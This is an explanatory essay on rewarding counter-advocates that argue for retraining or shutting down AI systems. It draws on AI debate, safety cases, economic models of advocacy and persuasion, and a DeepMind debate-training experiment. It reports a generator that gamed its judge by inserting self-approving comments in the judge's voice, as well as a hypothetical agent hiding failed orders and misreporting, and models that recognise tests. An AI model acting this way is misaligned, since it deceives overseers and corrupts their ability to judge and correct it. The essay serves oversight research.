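# How to reward a model or red team that argues for correcting an AI

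## What a counter-advocate does and what its reward can depend on

A counter-advocate is a model or a team of people whose job is to argue for shutting down or retraining an AI system. The AI under review may argue its own side, and a judge, who may be one person, a panel or another model, decides the case. What the counter-advocate's reward should depend on is an open question, because rewarding it for winning encourages it both to search harder for evidence and to exaggerate.

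The judge can leave the system running, retrain it to remove a fault and then return it to use, or shut it down for good. Retraining and shutdown both count as correction. The judge can err by correcting a system that has no fault worth correcting, or by missing a fault. A needless correction deprives the owner of a working tool or makes them pay for training the system did not need, while a missed fault lets the harm continue. No decision rule eliminates both errors while the judge is unsure, because requiring less evidence before correcting means missing fewer faults but correcting more sound systems.

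### Why a judge would want an opponent in the room

The AI under review may know more than the judge, because it did the work in question and can search its own records faster than a person can read them. It may also argue better than anyone on the panel. If it argues for its own continuation, it can select true records that make it look good, and the judge can't easily notice the ones it left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this difficulty more generally, noting that some behaviour is too hard for a person to understand without help and some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to detect. The people who built or bought the system do little to correct the problem, because they usually want it to keep running.

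Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy called AI debate. Two models take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a human judge, who may be far less capable than either, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. In their example, one model recommends Bali for a holiday, and the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can weigh both points once the debaters have raised them. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

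A counter-advocate starts with a side, unlike some critics in this line of work. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the judge a critic's stance on a proposed answer, and describes that critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. A counter-advocate can still report that it looked and found little, but whether it does depends a good deal on its reward.

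### What "reward" means for a model and for a person

For a model in training, reward is a number that some procedure assigns to the model's output. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The important thing about a reward is which behaviour it favours. The model need not want the reward or know that it exists.

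*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to reward a counter-advocate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgments provide the scores for training another. One model plays both the generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, which the training never updates, reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator wins. The generator's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if the generator wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic is also penalised for exceeding the word limit, and the penalty grows with the excess. The rewards don't depend on the correct answer to the problem, which the researchers used only to measure how well the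 training had worked.

A critic's instructions are separate from its reward. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic, one telling it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, the other telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic earned 1 − *r* under both. A critic can therefore be instructed to be fair while its training favours whatever wins votes. In other runs, the researchers prompted the model toward misaligned behaviour, and training on the reward still raised its accuracy, which suggests that the reward can outweigh the prompt. A model that is only prompted for the role, not trained for it, has no reward for it, so its behaviour depends on what its earlier training favoured.

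A human red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) is rewarded with pay and with standing, which includes future contracts, colleagues' respect and a reputation for finding what others missed. Standing is hard to remove as an incentive, so a firm on a flat fee may still want a striking finding or want to keep the client happy. People also respond to rewards they only expect, whereas training shapes a model through scores on many practice cases, so the model's reward has to depend on something the trainers can compute repeatedly.

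### A proposal to put AI systems "on trial"

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role close to that of a counter-advocate. In a safety case, developers argue, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Evaluators such as regulators then assess the argument. The paper recommends that a third-party red team write an opposing "risk case" and that evaluators review the two side by side.

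Clymer and colleagues worry that safety arguments will omit important considerations. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that this happens often and that evaluators may not notice the gaps. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft and proposed turning safety cases into risk cases, so that evaluators would concentrate on how things could fail. Clymer and colleagues would like several exchanges between the two sides and in-person discussion before the evaluators decide, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees.

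The proposal says little about reward. It suggests that regulators could fund competent red-teaming organisations and set up incentives for outside experts to take part, so that at least as much expert effort goes into risk cases as into safety cases. It doesn't specify whether the red team should earn more when the evaluators side with it, when it turns out to be right, or in neither case. The proposal is also mainly about whether to deploy a system. A companion recommendation addresses the correction of a running system by having auditors keep monitoring and revoke a certification when new evidence invalidates the safety case.

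Since then, safety cases have caught on more than counter-advocates have. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both draw on Clymer and colleagues to define safety cases, though the AI versions differ greatly from established practice in safety-critical industries. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for searches for "countercases". It added that trusting a red team's failure to break a system requires an argument that the team is "well-incentivised and sufficiently capable", but did not say what good incentives would be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a staged process in which the people who wrote a safety case first attack it themselves, then the organisation appoints internal challengers who had no direct part in building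 it, and then outsiders review it.

Developers have mostly adopted review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against human interests on their own initiative. An internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report with access to evidence it did not include. Both doubted some of the argument and evidence but agreed with its overall assessment of the risk. In its review of a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed chiefly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This criticism is useful, but a reviewer who may endorse the report has a different job from an opponent who must build the best case against it.

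Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, came closer to the opponent's job. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a stance they took from Leveson, and wrote three counter-cases following 2020 guidance on reviewing safety cases. DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight cannot do it. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines with no stealth involved. But no judge was due to rule on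 their case, and they had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case in any deployment decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also gave four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the largest training run, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire analyses models during training. None of them has the task of arguing for a shutdown.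 The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such rules limit an assessor's reasons to go easy on a client, but they don't give the assessor a reason to look for faults.

### A purchasing agent that may be hiding failed orders

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent places orders, follows up on deliveries and writes a weekly report. Some orders fail because a supplier rejects them or a payment bounces. A sound agent reports these failures, while a faulty one marks the orders as complete and writes a report that looks just as tidy. The company appoints a counter-advocate, gives it access to the agent's logs and the suppliers' accounts, and makes a manager the judge. The agent can answer the charges, and it has far more information about the orders than the manager does.

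The numbers are invented. One in ten such agents has the fault, so the base rate is 0.10. The costs of the manager's decision are as follows.

| | Agent is sound | Agent hides failed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 0 | 4 (missed fault) |
| Correct it | 1 (needless correction) | 0 |

Let *p* be the manager's probability that the agent has the fault. Correcting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of 4*p*. Correction is the cheaper choice when

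1 − *p* < 4*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.

If the manager knows only the base rate, *p* is 0.10. Leaving the agent running then has an expected loss of 0.4 and correcting it has an expected loss of 0.9, so the manager leaves it running by default. Over a hundred reviews, the manager would miss ten faults on average, for a total loss of 40. A counter-advocate can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.4 per review, which would require exposing every fault and never leading the manager to correct a sound agent.

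The counter-advocate can change the decision with evidence that falls well short of proof. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9 and must pass 1 to 4 before the manager should correct the agent, so the evidence must be more than 2.25 times as likely to appear with a faulty agent as with a sound one. Suppose the counter-advocate compares the agent's reports with the suppliers' accounts and finds a mismatch for 60% of faulty agents and 10% of sound ones, whose records contain innocent errors. A mismatch then raises *p* to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.40, and the manager should correct. If the manager corrects only after a mismatch, the average loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25 (0.04 × 4 for the faults that the comparison misses, plus 0.09 × 1 for the false alarms). The comparison is worth making if the effort it takes counts for less than 0.15 on the same scale. Nine of every fifteen corrections are still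 made to sound agents, although nobody has lied or misjudged anything, so a high share of needless corrections does not prove exaggeration.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. At four to one, the manager leaves the agent alone unless the counter-advocate makes a good case for correcting it. If a missed fault cost more than nine times as much as a needless correction, the threshold would drop below the base rate of 0.10, and the manager would correct the agent unless someone made a good case for leaving it alone. Once the company has shut the agent down, it may never learn whether the counter-advocate was right.

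### What the reward can depend on

The company can tie the counter-advocate's reward to any of these:

- The verdict: a verdict reward pays out whenever the manager decides to correct the agent, whether or not the agent had the fault.
- The accuracy of a stated probability: the counter-advocate names a probability that the agent is hiding failed orders, and an accuracy reward depends on how well that number matches the truth.
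- The change in the judge's belief: the manager writes down a probability before and after hearing the counter-advocate, and a belief-change reward depends on how much closer to the truth the second number is.
- Each confirmed fault: the counter-advocate earns a set amount for every hidden failed order that an independent check bears out.
- A mixture: the company combines two or more of these in one reward, or divides the work among several agents and rewards each on a different basis.

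## Paying for the verdict: more searching, and more exaggeration

A verdict reward is easy to administer because everyone can see what the judge decided, whereas the quality of the evidence is hard to measure in a contract or a training score. The best argument for rewarding the verdict comes from economics and concerns effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that someone who can pay only for decisions does better to hire two opposed partisans than one neutral investigator.

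### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent has three options: correct the agent, leave it as it is, or give it a larger budget. Evidence that the agent hid failed orders favours correction, and evidence that it handled difficult orders well favours the larger budget. If the company has both kinds of evidence, or neither, it leaves the agent as it is. Searching for either kind costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, whatever the other search finds.

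The company first considers hiring one investigator for both searches. It can't observe how hard the investigator works, so it pays a prize *w* if the decision moves in either direction. (Paying for no change would reward someone who did nothing.) An investigator who makes both searches wins the prize only if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). An investigator who makes one search wins with probability *x*. Making both is worthwhile only if

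2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*, that is, if *w* ≥ *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)].

The prize has to be large because proof of hidden failures and proof of good work cancel each other out. An investigator who already has proof of hidden failures loses the prize if further searching also turns up proof of good work.

Suppose the company instead hires two people, and pays the counter-advocate only for correction and the other advocate only for the larger budget. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), and wins nothing without searching. Each therefore searches if *w* ≥ *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)].

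With *K* = 1 and *x* = 0.4, the neutral investigator needs a prize of 12.5 and wins it 48% of the time, so the company expects to pay 6 for searches that cost 2. Each advocate needs a prize of 4.17 and wins it 24% of the time, so the company expects to pay the two advocates 2 in total, which just covers the cost of their work. The prize the neutral investigator needs grows without limit as *x* approaches one half, and above one half no prize is large enough, so verdict pay works worst for a neutral investigator who is good at finding things.

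Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restated and extended the model in *Sequential Advocacy*. They derived the same prize of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] for an advocate who searches before the other side, and confirmed that the original scheme pays advocates nothing beyond their costs.

Many reviews have only two options, correcting the agent or leaving it alone. If leaving it alone is the default, no payment for the verdict can make one investigator search both sides. An investigator paid for correction could lose the prize by finding evidence of good work, and one paid for leaving the agent alone can collect without searching. The company still needs two advocates, but it can save money by hearing them one after the other. Beniers and colleagues point out that someone inclined towards the status quo would first want to hear the case for change. If the counter-advocate finds nothing, nobody needs to search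 for a defence. If it finds something, the company can offer the defender *K*/*x*, or 2.5, for persuading the manager to leave the agent alone anyway. The company then expects to pay 1 for the counter-advocate and 0.4 for the defender, a total of 1.4, compared with 2 if both always searched.

The saving shrinks when searches take time and findings come out along the way. In the three-option case, suppose evidence of each kind exists with probability 0.8 and each round of searching finds existing evidence half the time. The chance of success is 0.4 in the first round and one third in the second, because a failed search makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Once one advocate has found something, the best the other can hope for is no change, so the company has to pay for that outcome to keep the other working. This means it will sometimes pay an advocate who did nothing. Under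 the formulas of Beniers and colleagues, each advocate expects to earn 1.4 more than their costs. If both must wait until the end to present their findings, the excess falls to 0.2. A company that pays for verdicts therefore has a reason to keep each side's findings from the other until a common deadline.

Partisans may have an advantage even when they aren't paid for decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's work to contracts that pay for information, and reports that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

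All of this concerns how hard people search. Beniers and colleagues rule out exaggeration by assuming that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, and that a search never finds a fault where there is none.

### Honest tests chosen to win

An advocate can mislead a judge without hiding or inventing anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an advocate who must report every result truthfully but may choose which tests to run. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully accurate investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, and half the people she convicts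 are innocent. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but each incriminating result still makes guilt as likely as innocence, so convicting is reasonable.

The same calculation applies to the purchasing agent, where the base rate of faults is 0.10 and the manager's threshold for correction is 0.20. The counter-advocate compares the agent's reports with the suppliers' accounts and can choose how large a difference counts as a mismatch. Suppose it sets the cutoff so low that every faulty agent fails the comparison and so do four in nine sound ones, because of a rounding error or a delivery logged a day late. Out of a hundred agents, 10 faulty ones and 40 sound ones fail. The probability of a fault after a failed comparison is then 10/50 = 0.20, which leaves the manager indifferent. A very slightly higher cutoff would tip the decision to correction.

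The counter-advocate can't do better than this. If the manager reasons correctly, their probabilities average to the base rate of 0.10 over many reviews, so the probability can reach 0.20 in at most 0.10/0.20 = 50% of reviews. The table compares this test with the alternatives, using the losses of 1 for a needless correction and 4 for a missed fault.

| Test (per 100 reviews) | Corrections | Needless corrections | Missed faults | Total loss |
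|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| The original comparison | 15 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| A test that settles the matter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The test chosen to win | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

When the counter-advocate chooses a test in order to win, four in five corrections are needless and the manager is no better off than with no tests. The company is worse off, because it has also paid the counter-advocate fifty prizes. A test that settled the matter would have earned it only ten, so rewarding it for the verdict gives it a reason to avoid the most informative test available.

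Fifty per cent is the maximum, and reaching it requires fine control over the tests. A counter-advocate that had only the original comparison would get fifteen corrections. But the basic behaviour does appear in laboratory experiments. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found strong support for Kamenica and Gentzkow's model when one person did the persuading. The persuaders used noisy signals, and the people they were persuading followed their suggestions.

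A manager could respond by committing in advance to a higher threshold. If the manager corrected only when the probability reached 0.50, the counter-advocate could get at most twenty corrections per hundred reviews, ten of them needless, and the total loss would fall to 10. This works only if there are better tests than the original comparison. With that comparison alone, a mismatch raises the probability to only 0.40, so the manager would never correct anything and the loss would return to 40.

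A verdict reward can also remove the motive to search. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an advocate gains from persuasion only if the judge would not already do what the advocate wants. If missed faults were harmful enough for the manager to correct the agent by default, the counter-advocate would get its reward without running a test, and running one could only put that reward at risk. So a verdict reward suits reviews in which the agent keeps running unless someone makes a case against it. If correction is the default, the defender has the motive to search instead.

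The prosecutor in the example cares only about conviction. Real prosecutors in the United States have a duty to seek justice rather than simply to win, as the Supreme Court set out in *Berger v. United States* (1935). The example therefore shows what a reward for convictions encourages, but it is not evidence of how prosecutors behave. A company could instruct a counter-advocate to follow a similar duty but, as with the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, the instruction would not change the reward.

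### What a sceptical judge can correct for

A judge who knows that the counter-advocate wants to win can discount what it presents, and under some conditions this solves the problem completely. Suppose the counter-advocate has checked a hundred orders and can prove how many the agent misreported, but cannot fake any misreports. The manager knows all this and assumes the lowest number consistent with the proof. A counter-advocate that found twenty misreported orders will show all twenty, because the manager would otherwise assume fewer. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so the manager learns the truth from a single interested party. Economists call this unravelling.

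Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this reasoning holds. One party can be enough if the judge thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and what the party wants. Otherwise, even several competing parties are not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge can need less knowledge and sophistication, and sometimes none.

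A manager reviewing an AI system often won't know how much evidence the counter-advocate had to choose from. A model can search years of logs in an afternoon and present one page. Suppose the counter-advocate runs the original comparison separately on each month's records, with independent results, and shows the manager one mismatch if it finds any. A sound agent has a 10% chance of a mismatch in one month but a 65% chance of at least one in ten months. A manager who thinks the counter-advocate searched only one month will put the probability of a fault at 0.40 and correct the agent. If the manager knows it searched ten, the probability is about 0.15 and the agent should keep running. A single mismatch justifies correction here only if the counter-advocate searched five months or fewer.

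Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people handle this kind of selection. A sender saw a number of signals about a hidden state and could show a receiver only one or three of them. The signals were genuine but noisy. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. Across six versions of the experiment, the researchers varied how many signals the sender could choose from, up to fifty, and told the receivers the number.

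Senders showed more favourable signals when they had more to choose from. Receivers grew more sceptical, as they should, but their guesses stayed too high in every version. They handled unselected evidence fairly well and made larger mistakes when senders had withheld bad signals or picked out good ones. Selection did more damage overall because it was much more common than withholding. This suggests that requiring the counter-advocate to fill a quota of evidence would achieve little, since one with plenty to choose from can fill it with favourable items. The receivers also had the advantage of knowing how many signals the sender could choose from, which a manager may not know.

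When the true state was low, a minority of senders declined to show high signals that would have misled the receiver. This made communication more informative than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. People can bring this scruple to the job, but a training score based only on verdicts does nothing to create or preserve it in a model.

The company could make the counter-advocate log every search and show the log to the manager, who could then apply the right discount. This is easier to do with a model than with a person. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give a reason why the counter-advocate might welcome the log. They study a sender who publicly commits to one test and can then privately run more and disclose only some of the results. If the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra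 tests the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to run them, the sender does worse than it could if it were limited to the announced test. A log would remove the manager's suspicion that results were being hidden. But it would also return the review to the conditions of the persuasion example, in which the manager sees every result and the counter-advocate still chooses the tests.

Scepticism also can't recover evidence that nobody looked for. Beniers and colleagues note that when searching takes effort, agents look only for information they want to supply, so they never have anything to conceal. A counter-advocate rewarded for correction has no reason to check whether the agent reported most failures promptly. It can hand over everything it found in good faith, and the evidence will still be one-sided. Silence also becomes harder to interpret when searching takes effort, because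 a counter-advocate that looked carefully and found nothing may look the same as one that barely searched.

### What an able opponent can correct for

The obvious remedy for a one-sided file is a defender who compiles the other side. In the persuasion example, a defender that can run any test it likes can undo the whole distortion. After a failed comparison, the probability of a fault is 0.20 and the manager is about to correct, so the defender has nothing to lose from another test and would gain if the result lowered the probability. When the probability is above zero but below 0.20, the counter-advocate also has nothing to lose and will ask for another test. One of them keeps testing until the manager knows the truth, and the loss falls from 40 per hundred reviews to zero.

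*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for competition never to leave the judge with less information than the advocates would have provided by colluding, regardless of what the advocates want. Whatever the others do, each advocate must be able to move the judge on its own to any more informative outcome that is possible.

In their example of what happens otherwise, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company does better by staying silent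 whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if both revealed. If each could also test the other's drug, they could settle on revealing everything.

An AI review can easily resemble the case where each company tests only its own product. The AI under review may have working notes and internal records that the counter-advocate cannot open, while the counter-advocate may have supplier accounts that the AI never sees. Giving both sides the same access would bring the review closer to meeting the condition. A difference in skill can have the same effect, because a side cannot use a test it doesn't know how to run.

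Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests are free, that everyone sees the results, and that neither side can drown out the other with useless material. The last assumption fits two language models and a busy manager poorly, because either model could submit a thousand pages and the manager might miss the one that matters.

*Information Gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2012) models two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence before a third party decides. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted, sampling more when their own cost was low and when their adversary's cost was high. They made mistakes 15% of the time, and they sampled too much (39%) more often than too little (8%). The last two rates must come from different sets of decisions, because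 they add up to neither 15% nor 100%. Participants showed little sign of learning over 40 matches.

The AI under review can usually search its own records easily, while the counter-advocate has to reconstruct them from outside. By this account, the counter-advocate will search less than the AI, which biases the evidence on file towards leaving the AI as it is. A larger verdict reward would offset some of this bias but also increase the incentive to exaggerate. Paying for access and computing time would lower the counter-advocate's costs without making a misleading victory more valuable.

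There is some direct evidence that a second advocate helps. In an experiment by Wu and Ye, two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader, and the one who spoke first relied less on noisy signals. But this only helps if the second advocate argues against the first in earnest. A developer may not want to train a system to argue hard for its own continuation, and a system trained to accept correction may offer little defence. The developer would then have to appoint a separate defender and decide what to reward it for.

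The case for competition weakens further when advocates can lie. As Vaccari (2023) notes, a judge who hears two well-informed opponents can always choose correctly if misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but in many situations people can misreport at a reasonable cost. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. In their model, the two sides never both testify. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the judge already expected. They find that a contest between the parties beats an inquiry run by the judge under some conditions and does worse under others. In the purchasing case, suppliers' accounts are fairly easy to check, but a claim that the agent meant to deceive is not. Penalties can deter only the lies that someone can later expose.

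### Choosing a winner by a rule fixed in advance

So far the judge has weighed the evidence and formed a probability. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) still reward each advocate for winning, but the winner is decided by a rule announced beforehand instead of the judge's impression.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists know all 40, and each wants to win. The politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can produce four genuine examples, so the examples alone don't show which side has more support.

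The politician can still find out which economist has more examples. Before the debate, the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four examples for each side, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The ranking has nothing to do with how persuasive the examples are. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70, so the economist with 8 wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.19%. Asking for several examples at once makes a large difference, because if each side submitted only one, the economist with 8 would win 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time.

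This rule works even if neither economist knows what evidence the other has. If they do know, the politician can do better. For each side, the politician marks about 0.45% of the possible sets at random, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. The stronger side holds about 162 marked sets on average, while the weaker side usually holds none. The politician also picks a winner in advance, at random, for each pair of marked sets. If the weaker side has a marked set, the stronger side can search its own marked sets for one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind errs with probability at most 0.000035, or about once in 29,000 debates.

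As the stronger side's advantage grows, the bound on the error rate also falls much faster when the sides know each other's evidence than when their evidence is private. With private evidence, it falls roughly in proportion to the ratio of the two sides' options, and Heckett and Conitzer show that in general no rule can improve on that rate. This is another reason to give the counter-advocate and the AI under review the same records, although doing so conflicts with keeping findings secret until a deadline, which would reduce what the company has to pay.

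In practice, the judge must be able to commit to the rule and check every example submitted, and the advocates must be able to find their best move under that rule. The rule in the minimum-wage example, written out in full, would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

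For correcting AI systems, the larger difficulty is that the side with more examples may be wrong. Suppose 40 of the purchasing agent's orders failed, and it reported 32 and hid 8. If the counter-advocate submits hidden failures and the agent submits honest reports, the agent will win under the random ranking more than 99% of the time. Yet an agent that hides one failure in five has the fault the company is worried about. The rule suits disputes about which of two things happened more often, but a single concealed payment may be reason enough to retrain an agent. A counter-advocate that had to win under this rule would do best to look for frequent small faults, and would have little reason to look for a serious fault that occurs once.

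## What models learned when they were rewarded for defeating another model

The economics of verdict rewards describes advocates who work out their best strategy in advance. A language model in training instead finds its strategy by trial and error, and researchers can read what it writes. In the experiments below, one model (the generator) answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The critic's role is the closest to that of a counter-advocate. Accepting a wrong answer is like missing a fault, and rejecting a right one is like making a needless correction.

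Before 2025, most debate experiments tested whether debate helped the judge. In early trials, human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. In a 2023 trial, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had more success with models in 2024, when the judge could not see the text under discussion. The same year, Kenton and an earlier team compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. Debate did slightly better, but according to *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, only one of the four judges tested did better with debate than unaided. Some judges were also very gullible. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described one that believed an unopposed model about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to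 Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters against copies of themselves, using a better-calibrated judge. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning. Those debaters argued for assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

### Google DeepMind's experiment with a trained critic

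Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent would stop a model from learning to fool its judge. Fooling the judge is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

The model that played both generator and critic was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was worse at mathematics than the generator it scored. Both players reasoned privately before writing, and the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. The judge's eight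 votes set the rewards, *r* for the generator and 1 − *r* for the critic. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critiques.

They compared this with two other ways of training the generator. One rewarded it for winning the judge's votes with no critic present. The other rewarded it for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what training on the judge's votes could achieve.

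| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that the runs with a critic had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained on true answers only once.

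The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Someone with no answer key would see only the rising reward, so they would not know when to stop training.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth. If *TP* is the number of right answers accepted, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted and *FN* right answers rejected, the coefficient is

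(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the purchasing case, a manager who follows the original comparison scores 0.42, and one who follows the test chosen to win scores 0.33. The coefficient ignores the costs of the two errors, so the second manager scores well above 0 despite losing as much as a manager with no test. In the DeepMind runs, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

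The generator that worked alone learned to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one example, the generator gave a wrong answer to a problem about a secretary's pile of letters, added that the critic could find no flaws, and won the judge's vote. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. An AI under review that had learned to defend itself without an opponent might behave similarly.

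These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. The gap in the judge's reward was much smaller. They suggest this is because a judge's blind spots may be similar across problems. If so, tricks that fool the judge in a counter-advocate's practice cases will probably work in real reviews too.

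The generator did not develop the same tricks when a critic was present, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The researchers don't fully understand why the critic helped. They suggest that because the judge stayed reliable, the generator kept learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to gain votes.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often agreed that a solution was correct. By late in training it rarely did, even though about three-quarters of the solutions were then correct. This is unsurprising given the reward, because agreeing with the generator gives it votes, while even a weak objection might win the critic one or two of the eight.

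Critics trained under two different prompts ended up equally adversarial. The fairer prompt called the critic an "honest broker" and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The other instructed a critic that could not find an error to avoid calling the solution correct and to point the judge to the part most worth checking.

Some of the critics' objections were good. They pointed out steps the generator had skipped and claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. The critics also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

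Two of the published exchanges show how hard it is to tell a good objection from a bad one by its tone. In one, the generator had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach an impossible value. The critic explained the error in under 100 words, and the judge voted for the critic. In the other, the generator had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. In both exchanges the critic claimed to have found the "single, outcome-changing error", so the judge could tell the objections apart only by checking the mathematics.

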